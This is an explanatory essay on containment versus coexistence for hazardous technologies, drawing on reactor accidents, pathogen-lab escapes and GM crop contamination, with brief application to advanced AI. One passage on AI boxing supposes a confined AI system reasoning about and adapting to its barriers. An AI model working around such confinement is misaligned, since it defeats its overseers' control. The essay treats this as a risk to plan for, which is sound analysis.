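# Containment and coexistence as strategies for hazardous technologies, and whether advanced AI can be contained

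## Two ways to handle a hazardous technology

Containment and coexistence are two strategies for keeping a technology that can do serious harm. Containment confines the hazard with barriers, such as walls, filters, locks, or genetic changes that kill an organism outside the laboratory. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens use this strategy. Under coexistence, a government allows the technology to operate in the open alongside its alternatives and sets rules to limit how much they mix, as in regions where some farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops while their neighbours grow conventional or organic ones. Developers and governments now face the same choice with advanced AI, and people disagree about whether anyone can contain it.

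### What counts as failure

Containment fails the first time a release causes harm, where a release is the unintended escape of a contained hazard. A laboratory that contains a virus for thirty years has still failed if the virus escapes in the thirty-first and makes people ill.

Coexistence has no such single moment of failure, because everyone who agrees to it expects some cross-contamination, meaning unwanted mixing between streams or compartments that should stay separate. In crops this is usually called admixture, and it happens when pollen drifts between fields or one machine handles both kinds of grain. Coexistence fails when mixing exceeds a tolerance threshold, the level a rule allows before a product loses its status or someone becomes liable. In the European Union's crop rules, that level is 0.9% for food without a GM label. Coexistence can also fail while every product stays under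 its threshold, if the alternative disappears. *Coexistence or contradiction?* (Levidow and Boschert, 2008) quotes a European farmers' organisation that wanted access to GM crops but feared a "point of no return", at which admixture had eliminated conventional seed and farmers no longer had a choice.

A regulator can rescue a failing coexistence rule by raising the threshold, but no such change can contain a virus already in circulation. Whether the alternative survives is therefore a stricter test of coexistence than whether the threshold is met, because raising the threshold cannot restore a lost seed line.

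The difference also shows in the way analysts define risk. A hazard, in the National Research Council's *Bioconfinement of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, a report by American scientific advisers, is an act or phenomenon that could produce harm. Risk is the product of two probabilities:

risk = P(exposure) × P(harm, given exposure)

Containment works almost entirely by limiting exposure. Coexistence accepts some exposure and depends on the resulting harm being small or on someone paying for it. If a single exposure would be catastrophic, coexistence can do very little.

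A society can also choose not to build a technology, or to pause work on it. Paul Berg, whose team at Stanford made the first recombinant DNA molecule in 1972, suspended the work that year after critics said its risks were unknown and potentially grave. As the National Research Council recounts, a moratorium on some experiments followed, and by June 1976 an advisory committee had replaced the pause with containment, agreeing on guidelines that paired a physical barrier with a biological one. A society can also rule out only some versions of a technology. The National Research Council considers the choice of which organisms to engineer to be itself a form of confinement, and advises against putting the gene for an industrial compound into a common food crop when a plant that nobody eats would serve.

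Abstaining from a technology is also risky. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar use "the dilemma" to mean the growing likelihood that new technologies and their absence could each lead to catastrophe.

### Other meanings of the two words

Containment and coexistence both have Cold War meanings. Containment was the American policy of keeping Soviet power from spreading, and "peaceful coexistence" was a slogan for rivalry between political systems without direct war. Levidow and Boschert compare this Cold War usage with European crop policy, which sought to manage a political and economic conflict over GM crops. They add that proxy wars multiplied while the slogan was in use.

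A newer sense of "containment" causes more confusion. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft AI, uses the word to mean society's "ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) reserves the literal idea, a "magic box" that seals a technology away, for extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. For everything else, he means guardrails made of interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms, of which regulation is only one. He thinks containment in this sense looks impossible, given the incentives that drive technology forward, but that it must nevertheless be possible.

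A technology can be contained by barriers without being contained in Suleyman's sense, and the reverse is also possible. Governments banned CFCs, the refrigerant gases, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed, and physical barriers played no part. Conversely, one laboratory's barriers could hold perfectly while a hundred other groups learned to make the same thing. Inspectors can test a barrier, but society's ability to shut a technology down is much harder to test without trying it, and it must be maintained indefinitely. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, from November 2025, says that people would have to contain and align a self-improving AI "constantly, in perpetuity". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. The essay extends this duty to every commercial laboratory, start-up and government.

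### The reactor containment building

Nuclear engineers measure how well barriers contain a hazard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011), the American rule for testing the buildings that enclose reactors, describes an "essentially leak-tight barrier" against uncontrolled releases of radioactivity. Before the reactor first runs, and at intervals afterwards, the operator pressurises the building and measures what percentage of the air inside, by weight, escapes in 24 hours. Each plant has a maximum allowable rate, which a Commission document gives as 0.1% a day for one plant. Under the general rule, the measured leak must stay below three quarters of the maximum.

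Much of the rule concerns openings such as doors, airlocks, valves and pipe seals, which are tested separately. If staff open an airlock while the building must be leak-tight, they must test the airlock within three days. The operator may not make repairs or adjustments between inspecting the building and testing it, so that the result reflects the building's normal condition.

Regulators can accept a small leak of radioactive gas because the gas thins out as it spreads, and a small escape does correspondingly little harm. One Nuclear Regulatory Commission study found that the risk to the surrounding population barely changes with the leak rate while the rate is low. The allowable rate could rise ten- to a hundredfold without significantly changing the estimated dose from an accident. So a containment strategy can have a tolerated quantity too, and it fails at the first release that does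 harm, which may come long after the first molecule gets out.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania tested such a building. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open while the control room's instruments showed it closed. Cooling water drained away, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the containment building stayed intact and held almost all of the radioactive material, even though the operators did not know that the core had melted. A large part of the appeal of a passive barrier is that it keeps working when its operators make mistakes like these.

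Some radioactivity did get out, and some of it was released deliberately. Two days after the accident, staff released gas from the plant's auxiliary building to relieve pressure on the cooling system, which caused enough alarm that the governor advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave. In July 1980 the clean-up crew vented about 43,000 curies of krypton from the reactor building. The roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem from the accident, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. It is fair to say the building largely held, but the safety margin was smaller than these doses suggest. For two days officials feared that a hydrogen bubble might rupture the reactor vessel and drop the core into the building, perhaps breaching it.

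### When safeguards fail together

A containment building is the last of several safeguards. Reactor designers practise defence in depth, which means combining different safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, list four physical barriers: the fuel material, the metal cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment building. These barriers sit within five levels of protection, including control systems and procedures for managing accidents.

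The weakness of the arrangement is common-cause failure, in which one event or error defeats several safeguards at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a database of such events at American nuclear plants, covering cases in which two or more components failed, were degraded, or had faults that would have stopped them from working when needed.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut all outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 46 minutes later the first tsunami wave arrived. *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011), a fact-finding report from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, estimates that the waves were over 14 metres high. The site had defences for 5.7 metres. The water left only one diesel generator working, and reactors 1 to 4 lost all their instruments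 and controls. Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* reports that the water also flooded some of the back-up batteries. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted. The plant had batteries as well as generators to back up its outside power, but seawater could disable the generators and some of the batteries together, so having both gave much less protection than it appeared to.

The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the engineered systems did remarkably well, even well beyond the conditions they were designed for. It criticizes a rudimentary version of defence in depth, the single-failure criterion, which asks whether a safety system would still work after any one component had failed. A plant can meet that criterion everywhere and still be disabled by a flood. The IAEA adds that flood damage is generally abrupt, because equipment works until the water reaches it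 and then stops. The agency calls this a cliff-edge effect and recommends diversity in essential safety functions, in addition to spare equipment and physical separation.

### Two invented examples

Some arithmetic helps here. The figures in both examples are invented and describe no real facility.

Suppose that fifty sites hold the same hazard, and that each has a 0.2% chance of a release in any year. A manager at one of them can look ahead twenty years and see a risk of about 4%. For all fifty together, with each site and year independent of the others, the chance of at least one release is

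1 − (1 − 0.002)^(50 × 20) = 1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.86

or about 86%, and the expected number of releases is two. To bring the 86% down to 10%, every site would have to become about nineteen times safer. Cutting the number of sites from fifty to two would bring it to about 8% with no improvement in safety at all. The National Research Council describes the same pattern for engineered organisms without putting numbers on it: the probability that confinement fails rises with the number of individuals, the area they occupy and the time they spend in the open.

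Now suppose that a hazard sits behind two barriers, each of which fails once in 100 trials. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Add a shared cause that defeats both barriers at once and strikes once in 1,000 trials. It might be a flood, or a technician who maintains both barriers and has misunderstood the manual. The chance that both fail becomes

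0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011

which is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the earlier figure. Separate tests would give little warning, since each barrier's own failure rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%. A third barrier of the same quality, open to the same shared cause, brings the joint failure rate down from 11 to 10 in 10,000. Halving the shared cause brings it down to 6.

A developer who multiplies the failure rates of several barriers is assuming that the barriers fail independently, and needs evidence for that assumption. The National Research Council asks for safety measures with "fundamentally different strengths and vulnerabilities", or at least for barriers whose failures do not trigger one another. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, when American inspectors find a fault in a nuclear plant's performance, a substantial part of its seriousness often comes from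 the possibility that it affects several components at once.

### Which strategy suits which hazard

Five properties of a hazard matter most in choosing between containment and coexistence, and the most important is whether the hazard copies itself. A leak of 0.1% a day can be acceptable for krypton from a reactor because krypton does not multiply. A virus, a fertile plant or a self-spreading program can multiply after it escapes, so the size of the first escape is a poor guide to the eventual harm. The National Research Council tells planners to assume that escaped genes will have the opportunity to multiply. A permitted leak rate makes no sense for such a hazard unless something outside the containment stops its growth.

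Coexistence requires detection, because no one can enforce a threshold without measuring it. Containment can work without detection while the barrier holds, but after a release, the time people have to act depends on how soon they detect it. At Three Mile Island, instruments detected small amounts of radioactive gas off the site by late morning on the first day of the accident.

The choice between containment and coexistence also depends on whether anyone can reverse a release. A company that releases an open-weight AI model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot recall it like a batch of food, because it has no way to reach the copies. A society can try coexistence and later change its mind if a release is easy to reverse, but if reversal is impossible, allowing the first release means accepting whatever follows from it.

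How long containment is likely to last depends on how many sites hold the hazard, as the fifty-site example shows, and that number rarely stays the same. Suleyman's questions for judging whether society can control a technology bear on this number: whether its price is falling, as it did for transistors but not for fighter jets; whether it is moving "from atoms toward bits"; and whether it needs scarce materials, machines or skills. A hazard that copies itself and cannot be recalled needs containment most, but containment will probably not last if hundreds of sites hold it. Coexistence is not a safe alternative in that case, and the argument for not building the technology, or for keeping it at very few sites, is strongest there.

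Finally, some hazards adapt to the barrier. Radioactive gas does not get better at leaking through gaps, but microbes multiply quickly and mutate, so the descendants of a deliberately weakened strain may cope better outdoors than the original did. An AI system might go further. Proposals for AI boxing would confine a system to a narrow, supervised channel to the world, and they must account for a system that can reason about that channel. Adaptation undermines the evidence for a barrier, because a clean test record covers only the hazard as it was during the tests. It also undermines calculations that treat barriers as independent, because the hazard becomes a shared cause of failure when a method that gets past one barrier tends to get past every other barrier of the same design.

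## Pathogen laboratories and their escapes

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens work under containment rules that date from the 1970s, when biologists had to decide how to restart the recombinant DNA experiments they had paused. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that experiments that seemed riskier should have stronger containment. American guidelines issued in 1976 applied this principle by setting four levels of physical containment. In 1984 American health agencies published a similar scale, biosafety levels 1 to 4, for work with pathogens in general.

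### What each level adds

Regulators grade organisms as well as laboratories. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), a news release from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes four hazard groups. Microbes in group 1 are unlikely to make anyone ill, and those in group 2 can infect laboratory staff but are unlikely to spread further. Group 3 microbes cause severe diseases that may spread but that doctors can usually prevent or treat. Group 4 microbes cause severe diseases that are likely to spread and usually have no treatment. Britain grades animal diseases on a separate scale. Foot-and-mouth virus rarely infects people, but it is in the top category of that scale because it spreads easily among livestock.

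A laboratory's level usually matches the risk group of the organism it handles. At level 1, staff work at an open bench. Level 2 adds restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that could put infectious droplets into the air. At level 3, air flows into the laboratory from the rest of the building, so droplets do not drift out.

A level 4 laboratory is a sealed space. Fans keep the air pressure lower inside than outside, so air leaks inwards through any gap, and fine filters clean the air on its way out. Staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply, or work through gloves built into gas-tight cabinets. They change clothes and shower before they leave. Heat or chemicals must kill any pathogens in the liquid waste before it reaches a public sewer. This barrier is far less passive than a reactor building, because it depends on constant upkeep of machinery and on people following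 the procedure every time.

### The drains at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007 tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey, in southern England. By the next day scientists had identified the strain, which was not known to circulate in nature. The only place in Britain known to hold it was the Pirbright site, a few kilometres away. The site's two main occupants were the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research laboratory, and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer. Both worked with the virus under the strictest category of licence.

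The government asked Brian Spratt, a microbiologist, to review the site's safety. In *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) reports that investigators found no defects in either laboratory's air handling or filtration. The virus probably escaped through the drains. Merial grew it in batches of 6,000 litres, and had grown 12,000 litres in the period when the cattle probably caught the disease. Chemical disinfection probably did not kill all the virus in such large volumes of waste. The waste then ran through old pipes, shared with the institute, to a final treatment plant where caustic soda was supposed to kill any remaining virus. Inspectors counted the pipes as part of the containment because live virus could be in them.

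The pipes leaked, so waste could escape before it reached the final treatment plant. The Health and Safety Executive found cracks, unsealed manholes, and tree roots growing through the pipework, and thought that heavy rain in July had made an escape more likely. Vehicles from nearby building work probably picked up contaminated soil, and some of them drove along a road that passes the first infected farm.

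The evidence for this route is circumstantial. Nobody showed by experiment that live virus had entered the pipes or the soil. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five positions in its genetic sequence and from the institute's at six, and the gap between five and six is too small to identify the source. Spratt thought the cause might never be established, though the drains remained the most likely explanation.

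Responsibility for the drains was unclear. A government research council owned the site and leased it to the institute, which sublet part of it to Merial. People had worried for several years that the pipes needed replacing. The institute, Merial and Defra (the farming and environment ministry) discussed the problem at length, but nobody provided the money. Defra licensed and inspected the laboratories and was also the institute's largest customer. Spratt put Defra's share of the institute's work at Pirbright at about 65%, and a later inquiry put its share of the funding there at 43%.

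Anderson's inquiry, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (2008), explains how a known risk went unmanaged. Defra's inspector knew that live virus was probably entering the drains and trusted the final treatment to kill it. Defra accepted this as a "tacit risk", and its senior managers did not know about the weaknesses at the site. The institute's safety officer apparently did not know that Merial's waste might contain live virus, although the institute ran the treatment plant. Inspectors usually made routine visits once a year and did not test the equipment. American reactor operators, by contrast, must pressurise their containment buildings and measure how much air leaks out.

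The disease reached eight premises, and officials had 2,160 animals slaughtered. They declared the outbreak over on 8 September, but the virus had already spread to a farm outside the zone they were watching, and they confirmed a case there four days later. Anderson puts the cost at £47 million for Defra and £100 million for the livestock industry. The government had already agreed to rebuild the whole site by 2011 for an estimated £121 million, which was less than the outbreak cost, and sound pipes alone would presumably have been much cheaper.

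On 19 November a faulty valve at Merial let live virus into the drains again. This time the drains contained it, because the government had required improvements to them as a condition of Merial's new licence. Communication had improved less, and the institute told Anderson's inquiry that nobody had informed it that Merial had resumed production. The Health and Safety Executive took over inspection from Defra and later prosecuted the institute, by then renamed the Pirbright Institute, for other breaches of its licence. No virus had escaped in those breaches, but the court fined the institute £22,000.

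### How SARS left the laboratory

Laboratory staff can also carry a pathogen out themselves. SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, killed almost 800 people before health authorities stopped the epidemic in July 2003. Over the next ten months the virus infected workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing.

The first person infected was a graduate student in Singapore, in August 2003, who was studying a different virus in a level 3 laboratory. The student's samples turned out to contain SARS virus as well. Investigators found poor records, defective equipment and too little training. In December, a researcher working at level 4 in a military laboratory in Taipei found a leaking bag of waste. The researcher, in a hurry to travel, cleaned up without proper protection and then flew to a conference in Singapore. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired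 infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, count 84 people exposed in the first incident and 74 in the second. None of them fell ill.

A worse escape happened in Beijing, where four people at the national virology institute caught SARS between February and April 2004. At least one was a student who did not work with the virus. The February infections probably came from a sample that staff had treated to kill the virus and then moved out of containment without anyone verifying that the treatment had worked. Some of the virus was still alive. The student who fell ill in March infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The authorities quarantined 747 people. Both February patients had been in hospital that month, but the authorities did not officially identify their infections until May, after the outbreak. If someone had recognised the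 infections in February, the institute could have looked for the source before the later ones occurred.

Air pressure and filters offer little protection when a worker is infected, because the worker can leave the laboratory before feeling ill. Pirbright's rules kept staff away from farms and zoos for a set period after they left the laboratory. A similar rule for a human disease would require staff to live apart from everyone else. Contact tracing and quarantine stopped SARS partly because patients mostly infected others after becoming visibly ill. Influenza can spread before people have symptoms, which makes an escape much harder to stop.

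### The disputed influenza of 1977

An escape of this kind may have started the 1977 influenza pandemic. In May of that year an H1N1 virus appeared in north-eastern China, and within months it had spread through the Soviet Union and then around the world. H1N1 had disappeared from humans in 1957. The illness was generally mild and mostly affected people under 25, who had never been exposed to the virus.

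The genes of the H1N1 influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 were almost identical to those of strains from about 1950. Influenza viruses mutate as they pass between people, so decades of unnoticed spread should have changed it a great deal. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* also considers whether the virus had lain dormant in someone's body, but notes that researchers have never found a dormant phase in influenza. The virus therefore most likely spent those years in a freezer.

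Researchers still dispute how the 1977 H1N1 influenza strain got out of the freezer. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, consider a laboratory accident, an escape from a live-vaccine trial, and deliberate release as a weapon. They conclude that nobody can settle the question without more evidence. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, by contrast, attributes the pandemic to an accidental release during laboratory work.

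Some second-hand testimony supports the vaccine trial explanation. According to Discover's *Preparing for a pandemic that never came ended up setting off another*, the microbiologist Peter Palese, who had talked with China's leading influenza expert, wrote in 2004 that the virus was thought to have come from trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. The timing also fits. A swine flu outbreak at an American army base in 1976 had prompted new work on H1N1 vaccines, and that April a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting urged extreme caution with live vaccines.

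*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* defends a natural origin. It points out that one of the virus's genes resembles that of a 1947 strain, so the virus was a mixture that could have formed in nature. It also argues that the laboratory responsible would have admitted the escape by now. The second argument is weak, because such accidents can be covered up for years. In 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk ran for several hours without an exhaust filter and released anthrax, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the country's leadership didn't admit the accident for 13 years.

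A vaccine trial seems at least as likely as a laboratory accident to have caused the 1977 pandemic. If a trial caused it, researchers gave people the virus on purpose, so the pandemic is poor evidence of how often laboratory barriers fail. Rozo and Gronvall make a similar point about the debate over gain-of-function research, where opponents often cite the pandemic. This research includes experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The United States paused funding for some of it in 2014, lifted the pause in 2017 and ordered a new one in May 2025.

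*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* describes a clearer near miss in 2005, when laboratories in 18 countries received test samples containing H2N2, a type of influenza that had not circulated since 1968. Health agencies told them to destroy the samples, and no outbreak followed.

### Counting infections and escapes

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and news reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 laboratory-acquired infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. Half of the infections were with a single type of salmonella, including 109 from one outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 American states. Most of the infections involved fairly ordinary microbes, which many more people handle, under lighter precautions, than handle more dangerous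 ones.

The escape that infected the most people came from a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made brucellosis vaccine for animals. In July and August 2019 the plant used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live bacteria over the surrounding area, leading to 10,528 infections. The first cases came to light in November. Blacksell and colleagues list four of the 16 escapes under vaccine plants. They list the Pirbright escape under research, but it would be a fifth vaccine-plant escape if Merial was the source. A vaccine plant may handle a less deadly organism than a level 4 laboratory does, but it grows far more of it, so small failures of disinfection matter much more. In its current laboratory manual, the WHO recommends basing precautions on an assessment of the risk, including the work itself.

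Later reviews give larger totals. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh et al., 2025) found 712 infections in reports from 2000 to 2024. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim et al., 2026) analysed 1,126 incidents, with 81 deaths and 148 outbreaks of five or more cases. It found that deaths depended mainly on how dangerous the pathogen was, while outbreaks depended more on how the laboratory worked. Facilities with higher containment did better.

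The strongest predictor of an outbreak in the 2026 study was incomplete inactivation, which means that staff handle a pathogen as dead when some of it is still alive. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* gives an odds ratio of 99.8, so the odds of an outbreak were about 100 times those for the baseline type of accident. For leaks of wastewater or infectious aerosols, the ratio was 5.9. The first ratio may be inflated because harmless failures of inactivation are missing from the data. A worker who is pricked by a needle knows at once, but a worker handling a supposedly dead sample has no reason to report anything until people fall ill. Some harmless failures are still discovered. In 2015, American military laboratories were found to have shipped live anthrax that they believed they had killed, though nobody caught the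 disease.

A leak rate is the number of escapes divided by the number of laboratories and the years they operated, and none of these totals gives one. The number of escapes is uncertain because few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Staff may also stay silent for fear of blame, and an infection caught at work can look like one caught at home. Counts differ even for well-documented events. Blacksell and colleagues count three SARS escapes, while *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts six because it treats each of the four Beijing infections separately.

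Canada has required laboratories to report incidents since 2015, and its records suggest how many infections are missing from public sources. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections. Blacksell and colleagues' search of public sources found only three infected people in Canada from 2000 to 2021. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 exposures that year, or 3.8 for every 100 licences, with two suspected infections. Most exposures infect nobody, so this figure should not be read as a rate of escapes.

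The number of laboratories is uncertain too. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 38 level 4 laboratories worldwide in about 2010, but only a rough figure of several thousand at level 3. If 3,000 laboratories could have had an escape like those on the list, sixteen escapes in 22 years would be about one for every 4,000 years of a laboratory's operation. If only a tenth of escapes became public, the true rate would be one for every 400 years. Across thousands of laboratories, the first rate implies an escape somewhere in the world every year or two, and the second implies several every year.

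### Smallpox and its two official sites

The containment of smallpox, the most successful case for any pathogen, began with a death. The disease last spread naturally in October 1977, in Somalia. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with it. Doctors took nearly two weeks to recognise the disease, and Parker died in September. The *Sixth Report* of the British Parliament's Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills attributes her death to an escape from a laboratory. Parker had worked on the floor above one that studied the virus. The official investigation thought the virus had probably travelled through an air duct, but other experts disputed this, and the route remains uncertain. A court acquitted the university of breaking safety law.

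In the mid-1970s, dozens of laboratories held smallpox virus. The WHO pressed them to destroy or hand over their stocks, and the Birmingham death made it harder to refuse. By 1984 only two sites officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The present sites are in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Siberia, and neither stock has had a known release. Keeping the virus at so few sites helps contain it as much as good barriers do.

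The other smallpox collections could be closed because hardly anyone still needed the virus. Smallpox infects only people, so once vaccination had stopped its spread, it could not return from animals, and hospitals had no patients to diagnose. Vaccine makers did not need it either, because smallpox vaccine contains a different, milder virus. Foot-and-mouth disease, by contrast, still circulates in many countries, so laboratories must be ready to diagnose it, and manufacturers grow the live virus by the thousand litres to make vaccine. A government that closed Pirbright would have had to get diagnosis and vaccine elsewhere.

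The arrangement also depends on staff at every laboratory knowing what is in their freezers. In July 2014, staff moving laboratories at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold store. The vials appeared to date from the 1950s, and tests showed some of the virus was still alive. Nobody was infected, but a third site had held smallpox virus throughout the thirty years when officially only two did.

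## StarLink maize and LibertyLink rice

Grain is even harder to track than a vial in a freezer, because a kernel looks the same with or without an added gene and merchants pour the harvests of many farms into the same silos. Two GM crops entered American food without permission. StarLink maize was on sale, but only for animal feed and industrial use, so keeping it out of food depended on that restriction. LibertyLink rice 601 was an experimental variety that nobody had sold, and its developer was supposed to confine it to field trials.

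### A rule about use

StarLink maize made its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9C, using a gene from a soil bacterium. Cry9C took longer to digest than similar proteins in other GM maize. Uchtmann (2002) reports in *StarLink* that it stayed intact for four hours in simulated stomach fluid. Most food allergens also resist digestion, although Cry9C lacked many of their other features. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, including those that plants make, could not decide whether people might become allergic to Cry9C. In May 1998 the agency registered StarLink for animal feed and industrial uses such as ethanol, while the company gathered more data.

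Growers had to sign agreements to keep the harvest out of food. Maize within 660 feet (about 200 metres) of a StarLink field had to stay out of food too, in case StarLink pollen had reached it. Under the terms for the 2000 crop, the variety's owner, by then Aventis CropScience, was liable if its customers broke the rules. Farmers planted about 350,000 acres of StarLink that year, or 0.4% of the country's maize.

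The grain trade had no way to carry out this rule. A farmer typically sells maize to a local elevator, a storage site that pools grain from many farms and sells it to mills, feedlots and exporters. Taylor and Tick point out in *The StarLink Case* that only the farmer knows for certain what was planted, and the farmer controls only the first sale. Buyers pay extra for some special types of maize, which gives growers a reason to keep them separate, but nobody paid extra for StarLink.

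Regulators control an ordinary pesticide by telling farmers how to spray it and testing food for residues. StarLink's pesticide was inside the grain, and the EPA had not required the company to supply a test for it. Some farmers did not know about the restriction or forgot it, according to an Aventis executive, and some harvested a small plot of StarLink together with everything else. Aventis had some warning of this. Of the 230 StarLink growers surveyed for the company in December 1999, two had sold the maize for food or export, and another 12.6% did not know what had happened to theirs after they sold it.

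### Recalls and mixed grain

On 18 September 2000 the Washington Post reported that a laboratory working for a coalition of campaign groups had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells four days later. The mill that supplied the flour said it bought only from farmers contracted to grow varieties on its own list, which included no GM maize, so a private separation scheme had apparently failed as well. The food industry eventually recalled more than 300 products, according to *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

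Aventis stopped selling the seed and paid for the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to buy the crop at 25 cents a bushel above the local price. This worked for the grain still on farms, which was most of it, but about 9 million bushels from the 2000 harvest had already left. USDA economists put the upper limit on mixed maize from that harvest at 124 million bushels, counting only what farmers had sold near mills before October. If both figures are roughly right, each bushel of StarLink that left a farm made about fourteen bushels suspect. Aventis estimated in March 2001 that elevators held more than 430 million bushels of mixed maize, mostly from the 1999 harvest.

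Mixed maize could still legally be fed to animals, which eat most of the American crop, so merchants redirected it to feed. Wet milling, which produces starch, syrup and oil, also helped. EPA's *White Paper on the Possible Presence of Cry9C Protein* explains that it removes almost all of the protein, unlike dry milling, which produces flour and meal.

Food makers and Japanese importers would accept no StarLink at all, and no practical test can guarantee that. A common method was to test 2,400 kernels from each lot. If one kernel in 500 was StarLink, the chance that the whole sample would be clean was

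0.998^2400 ≈ 0.008

so the test would catch more than 99% of such lots. At one kernel in 5,000, the chance of a clean sample rises to

0.9998^2400 ≈ 0.62

and most contaminated lots would pass. StarLink was therefore a form of coexistence with a tolerance threshold of zero for food. Regulators let farmers grow the crop in the open but judged the result by the standard of containment.

The protein also turned up in seed not sold as StarLink. By April 2001 at least 78 American seed companies had found it in their stock, so farmers who had never chosen StarLink could have planted it. The USDA offered to buy affected seed from small companies, at a cost of $15 million to $20 million. Maize growers usually buy new hybrid seed every year, which gives companies a chance to test the parent plants and remove an unwanted gene. USDA tests in 2006 and 2007 found no Cry9C in the samples. Removing a gene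 is much harder where farmers save their own seed, as many growers of traditional maize in Mexico do.

### The allergy question

In December 2000 the EPA's scientific advisers judged that Cry9C had a "medium likelihood" of being an allergen but was unlikely to make people allergic in practice, because food contained so little of it. Health agencies investigated people who had reported reactions, took blood samples from 17 of them and found no evidence that Cry9C was responsible. StarLink caused no known illness, but the investigation could easily have missed a rare allergy. The sample was small, some of the advisers doubted the blood test, and officials said they had no money for a wider search.

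Aventis asked the EPA to legalise the traces already in food, and later proposed a limit of 20 parts per billion. In July 2001 the advisers said the data did not support any particular safe level, and the agency declined to set one.

By then the EPA had also ended split approvals, which allowed a GM crop in feed but not in food. StarLink was the only crop that ever received one. The agency also began to require developers of crops that make pesticides to provide a quick way to detect the crops. Ending split approvals was the more important change, because regulators no longer relied on the grain trade to keep feed-only crops out of food. They would approve a crop for animals only if it was also safe for people to eat.

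### The rice that nobody sold

LibertyLink rice 601 carried a gene that let it survive glufosinate, a weedkiller sold as Liberty. Aventis began field trials in Puerto Rico in December 1998, continued them in four southern states and ended them in 2001. Bayer then bought the business. Endres and Gardner (2006), in *Genetically Engineered Rice*, report that two similar varieties were already approved in the United States, but Bayer kept them off the market because growers did not want rice that Japan and the European Union had not accepted. Neither company applied to sell 601.

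In January 2006 Riceland Foods, a large farmers' cooperative, found traces of GM material in rice from the 2005 harvest. It first assumed the material was maize or soya left in shared transport. More samples in May suggested that the rice itself was modified, and Bayer identified the variety as 601. The USDA learned of the problem on 31 July and announced it on 18 August, about five years after the last trial.

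USDA investigators spent more than a year looking for the source. They tested 57 rice varieties and found the modified genes in two, according to ISAAA's *USDA Concludes GM Rice Investigation* (2007). Cheniere contained 601, and CL131 contained 604, a related experimental rice. *USDA Concludes Genetically Engineered Rice Investigation* adds that Cheniere and 601 both grew from 1999 to 2001 at a Louisiana State University research station working under contract to Bayer.

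Pollen from 601 might have fertilised Cheniere there, or someone might have accidentally mixed the seeds. Rice mostly pollinates itself, so drifting pollen is a less likely explanation than it would be for maize. The station had grown 604 and CL131 at different times, so direct cross-pollination between them is unlikely. The investigators could not establish how either release happened, and the USDA took no enforcement action against Bayer. The investigators also found seven other cases in which someone had planted an experimental crop outside the permitted dates or failed to destroy it on time, as GMWatch's *Probe Into Tainted Rice Ends* reports.

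The timing and location make the research station a plausible source, but the evidence is circumstantial, as it was for the drains at Pirbright. Whatever the route, the gene had reached Cheniere's foundation seed, the stock that growers multiply to produce seed for sale. A small mistake at that stage can spread to many farms, because growers reproduce it each season as they multiply the seed.

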